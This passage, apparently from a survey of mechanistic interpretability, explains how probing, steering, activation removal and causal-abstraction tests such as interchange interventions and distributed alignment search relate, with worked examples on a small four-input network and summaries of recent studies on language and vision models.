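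The order of the network's steps could explain these results. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information about the count from the patches to the class token, so later layers would overwrite any change a researcher makes to that token. By the final layers the transfer would be over, and changes to the patches could no longer affect the answer. They call this account preliminary. If it is right, the two interventions failed for different reasons. The patches in the final layers carry information the network no longer uses, while the class token in the middle layers carries an early version of information the network will soon use.

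The middle-layer patches did not carry the exact count either. In one test, the target image contained only a rectangle. Copying in the rectangle's vector from a run with three objects raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. These vectors influence the count without determining it, so the probe for the exact count tested a stronger claim than the intervention did. The evidence comes from one trained network and 20 pairs of images. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS lists *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, while the other new studies in this section are preprints, two of them with only one author each.

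Researchers often test a readable direction in a language model by steering along it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, did this with gains and losses. Economists have found that people take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have realised by selling. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was realised. To get a direction, they subtracted the average activation for paper outcomes from the average for realised ones at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. In 91 per cent of 756 new pairs, the realised version lay further along this direction.

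They then added the direction to the model's activations while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. The median change in both was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly, by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "realised" and by 12 francs when they pushed towards "paper".

This null result is weak evidence that the distinction doesn't affect Gemma's wagers. The steering changed only the last position in the text, at one layer, so later layers could still take the original information from earlier positions. Even when Walsh and Barkett asked directly whether an outcome was realised, a strong push towards "realised" only raised how often the model favoured that answer from 14 to 20 per cent. (This check also had flaws, including duplicated instructions in some prompts.) If an intervention hardly changes the model's answers about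 a property, we shouldn't expect it to change a decision that might depend on that property. It's also possible that Gemma's wagers don't depend on the distinction in the first place. The study's main behavioural results pool 25 models, so they don't establish that Gemma's own wagers do.

The runs without steering provide better evidence that the model does not use the direction. Within pairs of prompts, the difference along the direction had almost no correlation with the difference in the wager (0.07) or in the chosen risk (0.00). This evidence is only correlational, but it does not depend on whether the steering worked.

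A failed attempt at steering can also hide a large effect on behaviour. In the single-author preprint *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Liu targeted "overthinking" errors, defined by behaviour as cases where the model gets a question right in at least six of ten attempts but fails in this one after a long chain of reasoning. A linear probe could distinguish these failures from correct attempts with 81.5 per cent accuracy. It was much worse at distinguishing them from other errors, with a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent. The abstract gives the balanced accuracy as 71.6 per cent, but according to the body of the paper this is the plain accuracy, and always guessing the more common label would score 66.7 per cent.

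Liu tried 29 ways of steering with fixed directions, and none reliably raised accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. By Liu's estimate, any single comparison had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The conclusion therefore depends on all 29 results together, and these are not independent because they share questions and use similar directions.

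Steering did change the answers, however. In the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, 38 to 56 per cent of them changed, although randomness in how the model generates text may account for some of this. A direction for "this attempt is going wrong" doesn't specify which option is right, so pushing along it can change an answer without correcting it. The probe tested whether the model's activations distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, whereas the steering tested the more demanding claim that a fixed push can turn failures into successes.

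Two further experiments suggest that the model does use something along this direction. Removing it at one layer lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the activations according to their current values, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Both results are modest evidence (p = 0.010 and 0.025) for a study with so many tests, and a second version of the removal had a smaller, nonsignificant effect. Liu also points out that removal may have lowered accuracy because the model needs this direction for correct reasoning, or because the direction overlaps with others that it needs. Under either explanation, the failed steering is not evidence that the direction is unused.

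Reading the signal was useful even without using it to control the model. A related probe estimated whether each answer was correct. When Liu discarded the 40 per cent of answers in which this probe had least confidence, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

### When the probe's direction is not the network's

Joshi and colleagues point out that many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions. A successful probe therefore doesn't show which of these directions the model uses, if any.

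Suppose a researcher tests the four-input network only on inputs where x2 is 0. Then h2 is always 0, so h1 and h1 − h2 show equally well whether the first pair differs. Steering along h1 changes some answers, but steering along h1 − h2 changes none because it leaves h1 + h2 unchanged. A researcher who had chosen h1 − h2 might therefore wrongly conclude that the network ignores whether the first pair differs, despite having a perfect probe for it.

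Liu's two sets of directions show that this ambiguity arises in practice. One came from the weights of trained probes and the other from differences between average activations. They classified three kinds of error almost equally well (51.2 and 51.5 per cent, where chance is 33), but the cosine similarity between corresponding directions was only 0.23 to 0.54.

A probe's weights can be a poor guide to what the network uses, even when the probe's direction does control behaviour. In a small preprint, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B while the model is instructed to answer incorrectly. Removing the probe's whole direction at layer 20 changed the model's answer between "True" and "False" on 18 per cent of statements, so reading and controlling agreed on this test. Whether such a probe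 reveals what a model believes is a separate question.

Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

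| Features removed | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The contrast was weaker when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

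The probe could still help find features the model uses, but ranking features by the probe's weights alone would be a mistake. A third method selected 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's output on actual inputs, which depends on how active a feature is as well as on its direction. Removing these features changed 17.6 per cent of answers, more than removing the 16 shared features did, although the method used no information about the model's own answers.

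A high rate of changed answers also isn't enough to justify a feature's name. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The removal pushed the model towards "False" rather than towards the truth, so it would be misleading to say the features control the model's honesty.

### Control over answers that decoders could not find

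In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, also a single-author preprint, Nadaf (2026) found that steering sometimes worked when the answer could not be read from the model's activations. This was more common than the reverse, which Nadaf had expected to find. The study covered twelve simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf averaged the activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average on prompts without them. Adding this difference, called a "function vector", to the activations in a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

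To test readout, Nadaf used the logit lens, which gets predictions from earlier layers by applying the model's output layer to their activations. A task counted as readable in a model if, at some layer, the lens ranked the right answer among its top ten for more than 10 per cent of inputs. It counted as steerable if steering produced the right answer more than 10 per cent of the time. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, 3 were only readable, 10 were only steerable and 1 was neither. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced the right capital up to 88 per cent of the time, but the lens found it for at most 6 per cent of inputs.

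The count of ten is approximate. One of these combinations reached 40 per cent with the best of eight prompt wordings but averaged 8.5 per cent, which is below the study's threshold. Another table in the preprint gives the count as 14.

Nadaf trained a stronger probe, small but nonlinear, on each of the ten cases, along with a control probe given randomly reassigned answers. The stronger probe resolved half of the cases. For Llama's capitals, it ranked the right answer in its top ten 40 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for the control, and four other cases also passed this test. The control mattered most for naming an object's colour, where the probe scored above 80 per cent in every model but so did its control, because there were only about eight colours to choose from.

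In the other five cases, the two tests concerned different variables, which helps explain why their results differed. Steering changed which task the model performed, while the decoders tested for the answer. A vector can make a model name capitals without containing "Paris" or any other capital. Consistent with this, when Nadaf applied the output layer to the function vectors themselves, the result was mostly unrelated words.

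The tests also used different runs. The decoders used runs with neither examples nor steering, in which the models often failed at the task. Llama's base model named the right capital in only 8 per cent of such runs, compared with 84 per cent when the prompt included five examples. A decoder is unlikely to find an answer the model isn't going to give. To test the same claim both ways, a researcher would have to decode the task instead of the answer, or decode the answer in runs where the model succeeds.

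Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs, with mixed results. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, the share of object colours that the lens could find rose from 1 to 92 per cent. In Llama's base model, the share of capitals it could find stayed below 8 per cent. The scoring may explain part of that gap. A steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens (words or word fragments), whereas the lens was scored on finding the capital's first token at a single position. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so it should find any capital that the model names immediately.

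Even where steering worked, it did not show that the models normally use the function vector to perform these tasks. Nadaf added between half and five times the vector and reported the best result over all strengths and layers. The larger multiples go well beyond the average difference that worked examples make. A more direct test would remove the vector's direction from runs that contain worked examples and check whether accuracy falls further than after removing random directions. The study's activation patching compared one steered run with another, so it did not test whether the models use the vector without steering.

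In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested unsteered runs this way, using models trained on both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, they found the direction that separates the average text token from the average image token, and removed it at one layer while the model worked on text alone. Accuracy at following a route described in words fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. In a similar test over several layers, removing as much of the activation along random directions did not produce this contrast between tasks.

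Removal is better evidence of normal use than steering, because it takes away only what the activations already contain. But it doesn't show what the model uses the direction for. The direction was defined by the difference between text and images, which could not vary in a test without images, so the model must depend on something else that lies along the direction. The pattern of damage suggests spatial information. The direction may also have a nearly constant component in text, and removing it could have disrupted the spatial tasks by pushing the activations outside their normal range.

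## Testing a claim about the network's algorithm

Even a clean intervention doesn't show what the network does with the information it uses. To claim that the network runs a particular algorithm is to specify which intermediate quantities it computes and how each affects the next (in Marr's terms, a claim at the algorithmic level). Causal abstraction is a theory for deriving predictions about interventions from such a claim. If the network runs the algorithm, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

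### Causal models and alignment maps

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. In the four-input network, the variables are the thirteen inputs and units, and the rules are the formulas given earlier. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values, overriding their rules, while the remaining rules apply as usual.

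The proposed algorithm has the same four inputs and three further variables:

- M1 is 1 if x1 = x2 and 0 otherwise
- M2 is 1 if x3 = x4 and 0 otherwise
- S is 1 ("same relation") if M1 = M2 and 0 ("different relation") otherwise

The alignment map connects the two models by assigning h1 and h2 to M1, h3 and h4 to M2, and the output y to S. It counts each pair as 1 if its two values are equal and 0 if they are not. It counts y as 1 if y is 0 and as 0 if y is above 0. The second hidden layer isn't assigned to any variable, so the claim doesn't cover what that layer's units carry.

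Now let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Let τ be the function that translates a full set of network values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω the function that translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this map if

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate, where Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. In words, one can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same values. Geiger and colleagues, who designed the four-input network, build their definition of implementing an algorithm on this condition.

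### An interchange by hand

The base, the run we will change, has the input 1,1,0,1. Its first pair matches and its second differs, so the output is 0.01 and the answer is "different". The source, the run that supplies new values, has the input 0,1,0,0, which gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. Putting those two values into the base run gives the following.

| | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | g1, g2, g3, g4 | y | Network's values translated (M1, M2, S) | Algorithm's values (M1, M2, S) |
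|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After the swap | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The matching intervention for the last column sets M1 to 0, its value on the source input. M2 is still 0, so the algorithm now classifies the two pairs as having the same relation. The network's answer also changes to "same", and the translated values agree with the algorithm's at every variable.

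The condition requires this for every choice of base and source. There are 256 ordered pairs of inputs for a swap of M1 alone, and 4,096 combinations for a swap of both variables from separate sources. We don't need to run them all, because each swap in this network reproduces the activations of an ordinary run. For example, the swap above produces the same activations as the input 0,1,0,1. Since the network gives the correct output for all sixteen inputs, the condition holds for every swap. In a network whose units mix the two pairs, correct outputs would not guarantee that the condition holds.

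A researcher can also build the map instead of guessing it. *Causal Abstraction* describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the network and the algorithm on the same inputs, then maps each activation pattern to the value that the algorithm's variable takes on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations at a site but different values of the variable, no map exists for that site. For example, no map exists from the first hidden layer to "x1 equals x3" because, as shown earlier, the layer is at zero for both 0,0,0,0 and 0,0,1,1, and x1 equals x3 only in the first of these inputs.

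### The limits of the map

Under the map above, M1 is 1 (a match) whenever h1 and h2 are equal. Suppose we set both to 0.5, which no input produces, while the second pair matches. M1 is then 1, so the algorithm predicts "same". But the network's later layers use only the sum of h1 and h2, which is 1, just as it is when the first pair differs, so the network outputs "different".

The claim that the network runs this algorithm therefore holds only for the sixteen inputs and for swaps of activations between them. *Causal Abstraction* includes this restriction in the definition by leaving the map undefined for values that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives agreement on swaps alone a separate name, interchange abstraction, because this weaker relation may be all that researchers can check in practice.

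Another map covers more states by setting M1 to "match" when h1 + h2 is 0 and to "differ" when the sum is positive. This map is correct for (0.5, 0.5), but it fails when the sum is positive and below about 0.005. The network then outputs "different" whether the second pair matches or differs, which the algorithm would not do for either value of M1. Even a network designed to run an algorithm can therefore have states that the algorithm does not describe.

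### Counting the successes

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a single variable M and a proposed site,

IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which τ(L(b; site ← s)) = H(b; M ← s),

where b is the base input, s the source, and the arrow means "takes its value from the run on". Here L( ) and H( ) stand for the final outputs only. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, the measure ignores the algorithm's other variables, its rules and the connections between them.

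The table gives the IIA for M1 at several sites in the four-input network, over all 256 pairs of inputs.

| What the swap replaces | IIA for M1 |
|---|---|
| The direction h1 − h2 | 50% |
| g3 | 62.5% |
| h1 | 68.75% |
| The direction h1 + h2 | 100% |
| Both h1 and h2 | 100% |

The direction h1 − h2 has no effect on the answer and still scores 50 per cent. In half of the base–source combinations, the two inputs agree on whether the first pair matches, so the algorithm predicts no change and a swap that does nothing is counted as correct. The baseline for a task like this one is therefore 50 per cent, not zero. The low score for g3 is more surprising, since a probe on g3 would identify M1 perfectly. The score is low because g1 and g2 also depend on the first pair, and changing g3 alone leaves them at their old values.

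An IIA of 100 per cent shows that a site carries what the later computation needs to get M1, which may be M1 itself or only the values from which the network computes it. For example, swapping x1 and x2 themselves would score 100 per cent, although the network has not yet compared them at the input layer.

### Learning a rotation

To test whether a trained network uses an algorithm, a researcher first has to find the sites that might encode the algorithm's variables. Trying groups of neurons one after another is slow, and the variables may not correspond to neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second problem with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. The algorithm has one variable for each input, but the network's hidden layer rotates the point (x1, x2)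 by 20 degrees. The network answers "yes" if the two hidden activations add up to more than 1.8.

If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing the first variable should make both inputs 1 and the answer "yes". The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing the base's first activation with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the answer is still "no". If the researcher first rotates both vectors back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1) again. Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating it forward gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88. The answer is now "yes", so the algorithm fits the network, but only in rotated coordinates.

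Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions to give each variable. The method starts from an arbitrary rotation, swaps the chosen coordinates between many pairs of runs, and compares the network's outputs with those the algorithm predicts. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed. For one variable, each swap replaces the base activations h_b with

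h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b),

where h_s is the source activations and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula changes the part of the vector that lies along those directions and preserves the rest.

In the first two hidden units of the four-input network, the best single direction for M1 is h1 + h2. The remaining direction, h1 − h2, shows which member of the pair is larger. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this part of the method as a separate subspace for activity that does not affect behaviour. Swapping along h1 + h2 from the source state (0, 1) into the base state (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. The swap still has the predicted effect because the sum takes one of its two normal values. A perfect score on rotated swaps can therefore depend on how the network behaves outside its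 normal states.

The number of dimensions affects the result, and the original method requires a manual search for it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Both versions give the researcher an instruction for intervening, which is how *PLOT* (2026) describes proposed sites in general, but neither produces the map from activations to values.

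### A trained network on the same task

Geiger, Wu and colleagues used the method on networks that they had trained, rather than designed, to determine whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. Each object was a random vector, and the networks were perfectly accurate even on vectors absent from their training data. The researchers compared three candidate algorithms that solve the task. The first computes both M1 and M2, the second computes only M1 and leaves the rest to the final step, and the third stores the identity of the first object.

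| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Best learned rotation | Best group of neurons found by search | Neuron groups closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

These scores are for the first hidden layer, and guessing would give about 50 per cent. The second algorithm's high score is consistent with the first's, since the second algorithm is the first with one variable left out. In the later layers, the rotation's scores were much lower for the first two algorithms, at most 67 per cent, and stayed close to guessing for the third. The four-input network likewise compares the pairs in its second hidden layer and doesn't need the separate results after that.

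The evidence that no grouping of neurons fits the algorithm is weaker than the evidence that a rotation does, although the result is often summarised as showing both. The search tried only windows of neighbouring neurons, and for the full algorithm it missed groups that scored 73 per cent. The rotation scores are also favourable, because they were measured on the data used to train the rotation and each is the best of three attempts. As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried to fit a rotation to networks with random weights. This did not raise the score in small networks but did in very wide ones, which is an early sign that a flexible enough map can make an algorithm fit a network that has not learned it.

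They also checked whether the subspace for M1 held the relation itself or only the information needed to compute it. Within that subspace, they searched for a smaller one that carried the identity of the first object. The best one scored 51 per cent, so the network seems to store the relation without the objects. The same check had a different result in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word. In the ninth layer, a subspace for the relation between the two words ("dog" entails "mammal", for instance) had an IIA of 100 per cent, but it could be split into parts that carried the identities of the words, with scores of 97 to 98 per cent. BERT may therefore not have computed the relation by that point.

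### Two algorithms for adding months

The most persuasive tests on language models are those whose results would differ depending on which algorithm the model uses. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents months on a circle, so it might add by moving round the circle, like the modular-addition networks described earlier. Or it might compute the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

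Distributed alignment search located both inputs (the starting month and the number of months to add) with an IIA above 95 per cent just before one component of layer 18. Just after it, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the score for the answer reached 100 per cent. So the model combines the inputs there, but we would expect that under either algorithm.

Feucht and colleagues then swapped activations between different tasks. If the model goes round the circle, questions whose sums are 3 and 15 should leave the same result, March. If it computes the sum first, the results should differ. When they copied each result into a plain addition prompt, the model gave different numbers for the two, and never a month. It gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, including those where it added a stray 100, such as 114 instead of 14. In the other direction, copying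 from 6 + 8 into a question about months should produce February, and swaps of this kind succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time across months, weekdays and hours. These scores are well below 95 per cent, but they are better evidence that the model computes the ordinary sum, because a model that went round the circle could hardly have produced them.

### What a partial fit supports

Suppose a variable has an IIA of 85 per cent in a task with two equally common answers. This means that, over the stated pairs of inputs, the algorithm correctly predicted the network's answer after a swap 85 per cent of the time on average. It doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm with 15 per cent noise. If the algorithm predicts no change in half of the pairs, it could be right on all of those and on only 70 per cent of the pairs where the answer should change. It could also fit perfectly on 70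 per cent of all pairs and do no better than a coin toss on the rest. *Causal Abstraction* allows measures other than the average, including the worst case, under which a single failed swap would count as complete failure.

A site may even get a middling score when it carries a different variable from the one being tested. The unit h1, for example, scores 68.75 per cent for M1. The reason becomes clear when the inputs are divided into the four whose first pair is 0,1 and the twelve whose first pair is not. Swapping h1 between two inputs in the same group always has the predicted effect, but swapping it between groups does so only one time in six. Every failure involves a first pair whose second member is larger, which is the case that h2 detects, so the failures suggest that the site should also include h2.

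*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this kind of sorting. It linked two examples if swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and searched for the largest set in which all the examples were linked to each other. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed this into a method for improving a hypothesis. They use only inputs that the network answers correctly, find a site, and look for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked. Then they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Only new inputs can show that the boundary between groups is real, because the researchers chose the groups for their successful swaps.

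In one test, GPT-2 small had learned to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple facts about the input. A site partway through the network had an IIA of about 78 per cent for the final answer. Sorting produced one group in which "A and B" was false and another in which it was true. In the first group the answer is just C, so a site that carried only C would pass every swap. If A, B and C are each true half the time, as in the data used here, such a site would score 81 per cent for the final answer over all pairs, so a score near 80 per cent can come from a site that lacks two of the three facts. Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the full structure. They could also rule out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer.

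The method also worked for testing the hypothesis that Gemma 2 2B uses a statement's position to find an item in a list of ten short statements, such as who filled which cup. Only 24 per cent of pairs were linked. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last, and the hypothesis failed for those in the middle. A classifier that used the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the IIA was 98 per cent. The model therefore relies on position near the ends of the list, but how it finds items in the middle needs another explanation.

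However, success within a group supports the algorithm only if the group contains pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change. In the "(A and B) or C" test, the answer is always "true" in the second group, so the algorithm predicts no change and any swap that leaves the output unchanged will pass. The same problem arose when Li and colleagues looked for the language of a city in Llama 3.1 8B. The overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, but sorting produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with scores of about 98 per cent. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so these scores are no evidence that the site represents language. Li and colleagues conclude that the site fails to represent language in general.

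Sorting can also lead to a hypothesis that combines different algorithms for different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested such combinations on GPT-2 small, in arithmetic and logic tasks, and allowed some inputs to have no intermediate variables. This makes a perfect score easy to get, because an algorithm that goes straight from input to answer fits any network that answers correctly. The paper therefore reports accuracy together with the number of inputs for which the hypothesis includes intermediate variables. At every level of accuracy, the combined algorithms covered more inputs than the single ones did.

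## How freely a network may be matched to an algorithm

An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm and an alignment map together. If the map is flexible enough, it can produce the predicted results no matter what the network computes. Philosophers of mind faced this problem before interpretability researchers did, when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.

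### Triviality arguments

On one early account, a system implements a computation if we can pair its successive physical states with the successive states of the computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial, because such a pairing exists for almost any system. Suppose a stone warms in the sun from 10 to 12 degrees, and a program passes through three states. We can pair 10 degrees with the program's first state, 11 with its second and 12 with its third. On this account, the stone implements the program, and under another pairing it implements a different one.

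David Chalmers replied in 1996 that pairing whole states ignores the structure of the computation. Most computations have parts, such as the separate results for the two pairs in the running example. On Chalmers's account, a system implements a computation only if it has a distinct part for each of these, and its parts affect one another as they do in the computation. They must also do so in cases where one part had been in a different state. The stone fails because it has no separate part for the first pair's result that we could change to get the answer "different". Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's requirement.

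### A map for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the causal requirement doesn't prevent triviality if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Such a map describes a layer's activations by an equal number of new coordinates, and its inverse turns the coordinates back into activations. A swap replaces one of the new coordinates with its value from another run. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

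- The inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. (This is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
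- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an invertible map under which the algorithm fits the network perfectly for every swap between inputs. The theorem covers only algorithms and networks that give the same answers, so the common summary, that any network matches any algorithm, is too broad.

The proof uses new coordinates, each of which identifies the input on its own and so determines the value of every variable in any algorithm. Swapping one coordinate between two runs creates a combination that no input produces, so the proof can assign it activations from which the rest of the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The spare coordinates preserve the values of earlier variables, so the same construction works layer by layer.

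We can do one step of this by hand. The four-input network compares x1 with x2 and x3 with x4. Suppose someone claims that the network instead compares x1 with x3, and then compares that result with whether x2 equals x4. This algorithm gives the same answers as the network on all sixteen inputs. No map supports the claim at the first hidden layer because, as shown earlier, that layer has lost some of the information the algorithm needs. Suppose we add two units to the layer that copy x1 and x3 but have no outgoing connections. The network's computation stays the same, but every input now produces a different vector in this layer.

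The map can number the inputs from 1 to 16 and give input k the new coordinates (k, k, k, k, k, k), with the first coordinate standing for whether x1 equals x3. Swapping that coordinate from input 5 into a run on input 9 gives (5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9). There are 240 such combinations, and the algorithm predicts "different" for half of them. The map turns each of those into the activations (a, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with a different a above 1 each time, and the network then outputs 0.01·a, which means "different". It turns each of the other 120 into (a, 0, a, 0, 0, 0), for which the network outputs 0, or "same". Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, and the network already classifies those cases correctly. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100 per cent even though the network never compares x1 with x3, because the map's designer worked out the answers and built them into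 the map.

### Maps that training can find

The theorem shows that these maps exist, but not that they can be found by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of map: one that assigns variables to neurons, one that first rotates the activations, and a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it.

The first experiments used networks trained on the same task as the running example, with vectors in place of binary digits. With rotations, the IIA for the pair-by-pair algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study of this task. With the reversible network, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The drop therefore reflects how the third layer stores the information and doesn't show that the information is gone. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights.

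The results on language models were more extreme. As in the earlier example with Mary and John, the models had to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one variable, whether the giver is named first or second, and outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn this task, but the reversible network reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

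A model that can't do a task can still match an algorithm that can, because IIA scores only the runs with a swap, and a flexible map can send almost every swap to activations that give the right answer. Swapping an input with itself would expose the model's failure, since the activations don't change and the model gives its original answer, but random pairs of inputs rarely include such a swap.

Simpler maps did better as training went on. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a reversible network with eight layers fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Versions with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them inclined to favour linear maps, but that they can't turn the intuition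 into a formal argument.

Every kind of map failed for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. IIA stayed near 50 per cent, the level of guessing. The activations probably did contain the object's identity, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activation vector. The reversible network could fit the algorithm to over 99 per cent of 1,000 training examples, but to no more than about 55 per cent of 1.28 million. It seems to have been too small to memorise a map for so many cases.

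In their most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used. The task was to answer "true" if the middle of three pairs of objects matched and at least one outer pair did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and answers "true" only if both checks succeed. They trained two networks, one to use each algorithm, then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer, where the training had placed each algorithm's variables.

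| Algorithm the network learned to use | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "both match" checks, then "or" | The same | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Two "both match" checks, then "or" | The other | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Middle pair and outer pairs, then "and" | The same | 100% | 100% |
| Middle pair and outer pairs, then "and" | The other | 65% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm, but the more powerful maps did not distinguish the two algorithms. The training weakens this result as support for linear maps, because it had forced each network to store its variables in particular neurons, where a rotation would easily find them. A network that stored its variables in a curved form might fail the same test even if it used the algorithm.

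Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume something they might want to find out, namely how the network stores information. If they allow more complex maps, they need a principled way to balance complexity against accuracy, and nobody has one. The same disagreement arose over how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, using linear maps for features that researchers have reason to think are linear.

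### Linear maps can mislead too

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping activations along even a single direction can be misleading, because the direction may combine two others, one that varies with the information but has no effect on the output and one that affects the output but is normally dormant.

We can illustrate this by adding two different units, c and d, to the first hidden layer of the four-input network. Unit c is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches, but has no outgoing connections. Unit d is 0 on every input, but feeds into the second hidden layer with twice the weights of h1. Swapping either unit alone between runs has no effect, because later layers don't receive c and the value of d never changes. But swapping along the direction halfway between them does change the output. If the first pair matches in the base and differs in the source,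 the swap changes (c, d) from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Because d's weights are doubled, this has the same effect as raising h1 + h2 by 1, and the network responds as if the first pair differed. A swap the other way sets d to −0.5 and has the opposite effect. This direction therefore has an IIA of 100 per cent for whether the first pair matches, although it doesn't affect the output in any ordinary run.

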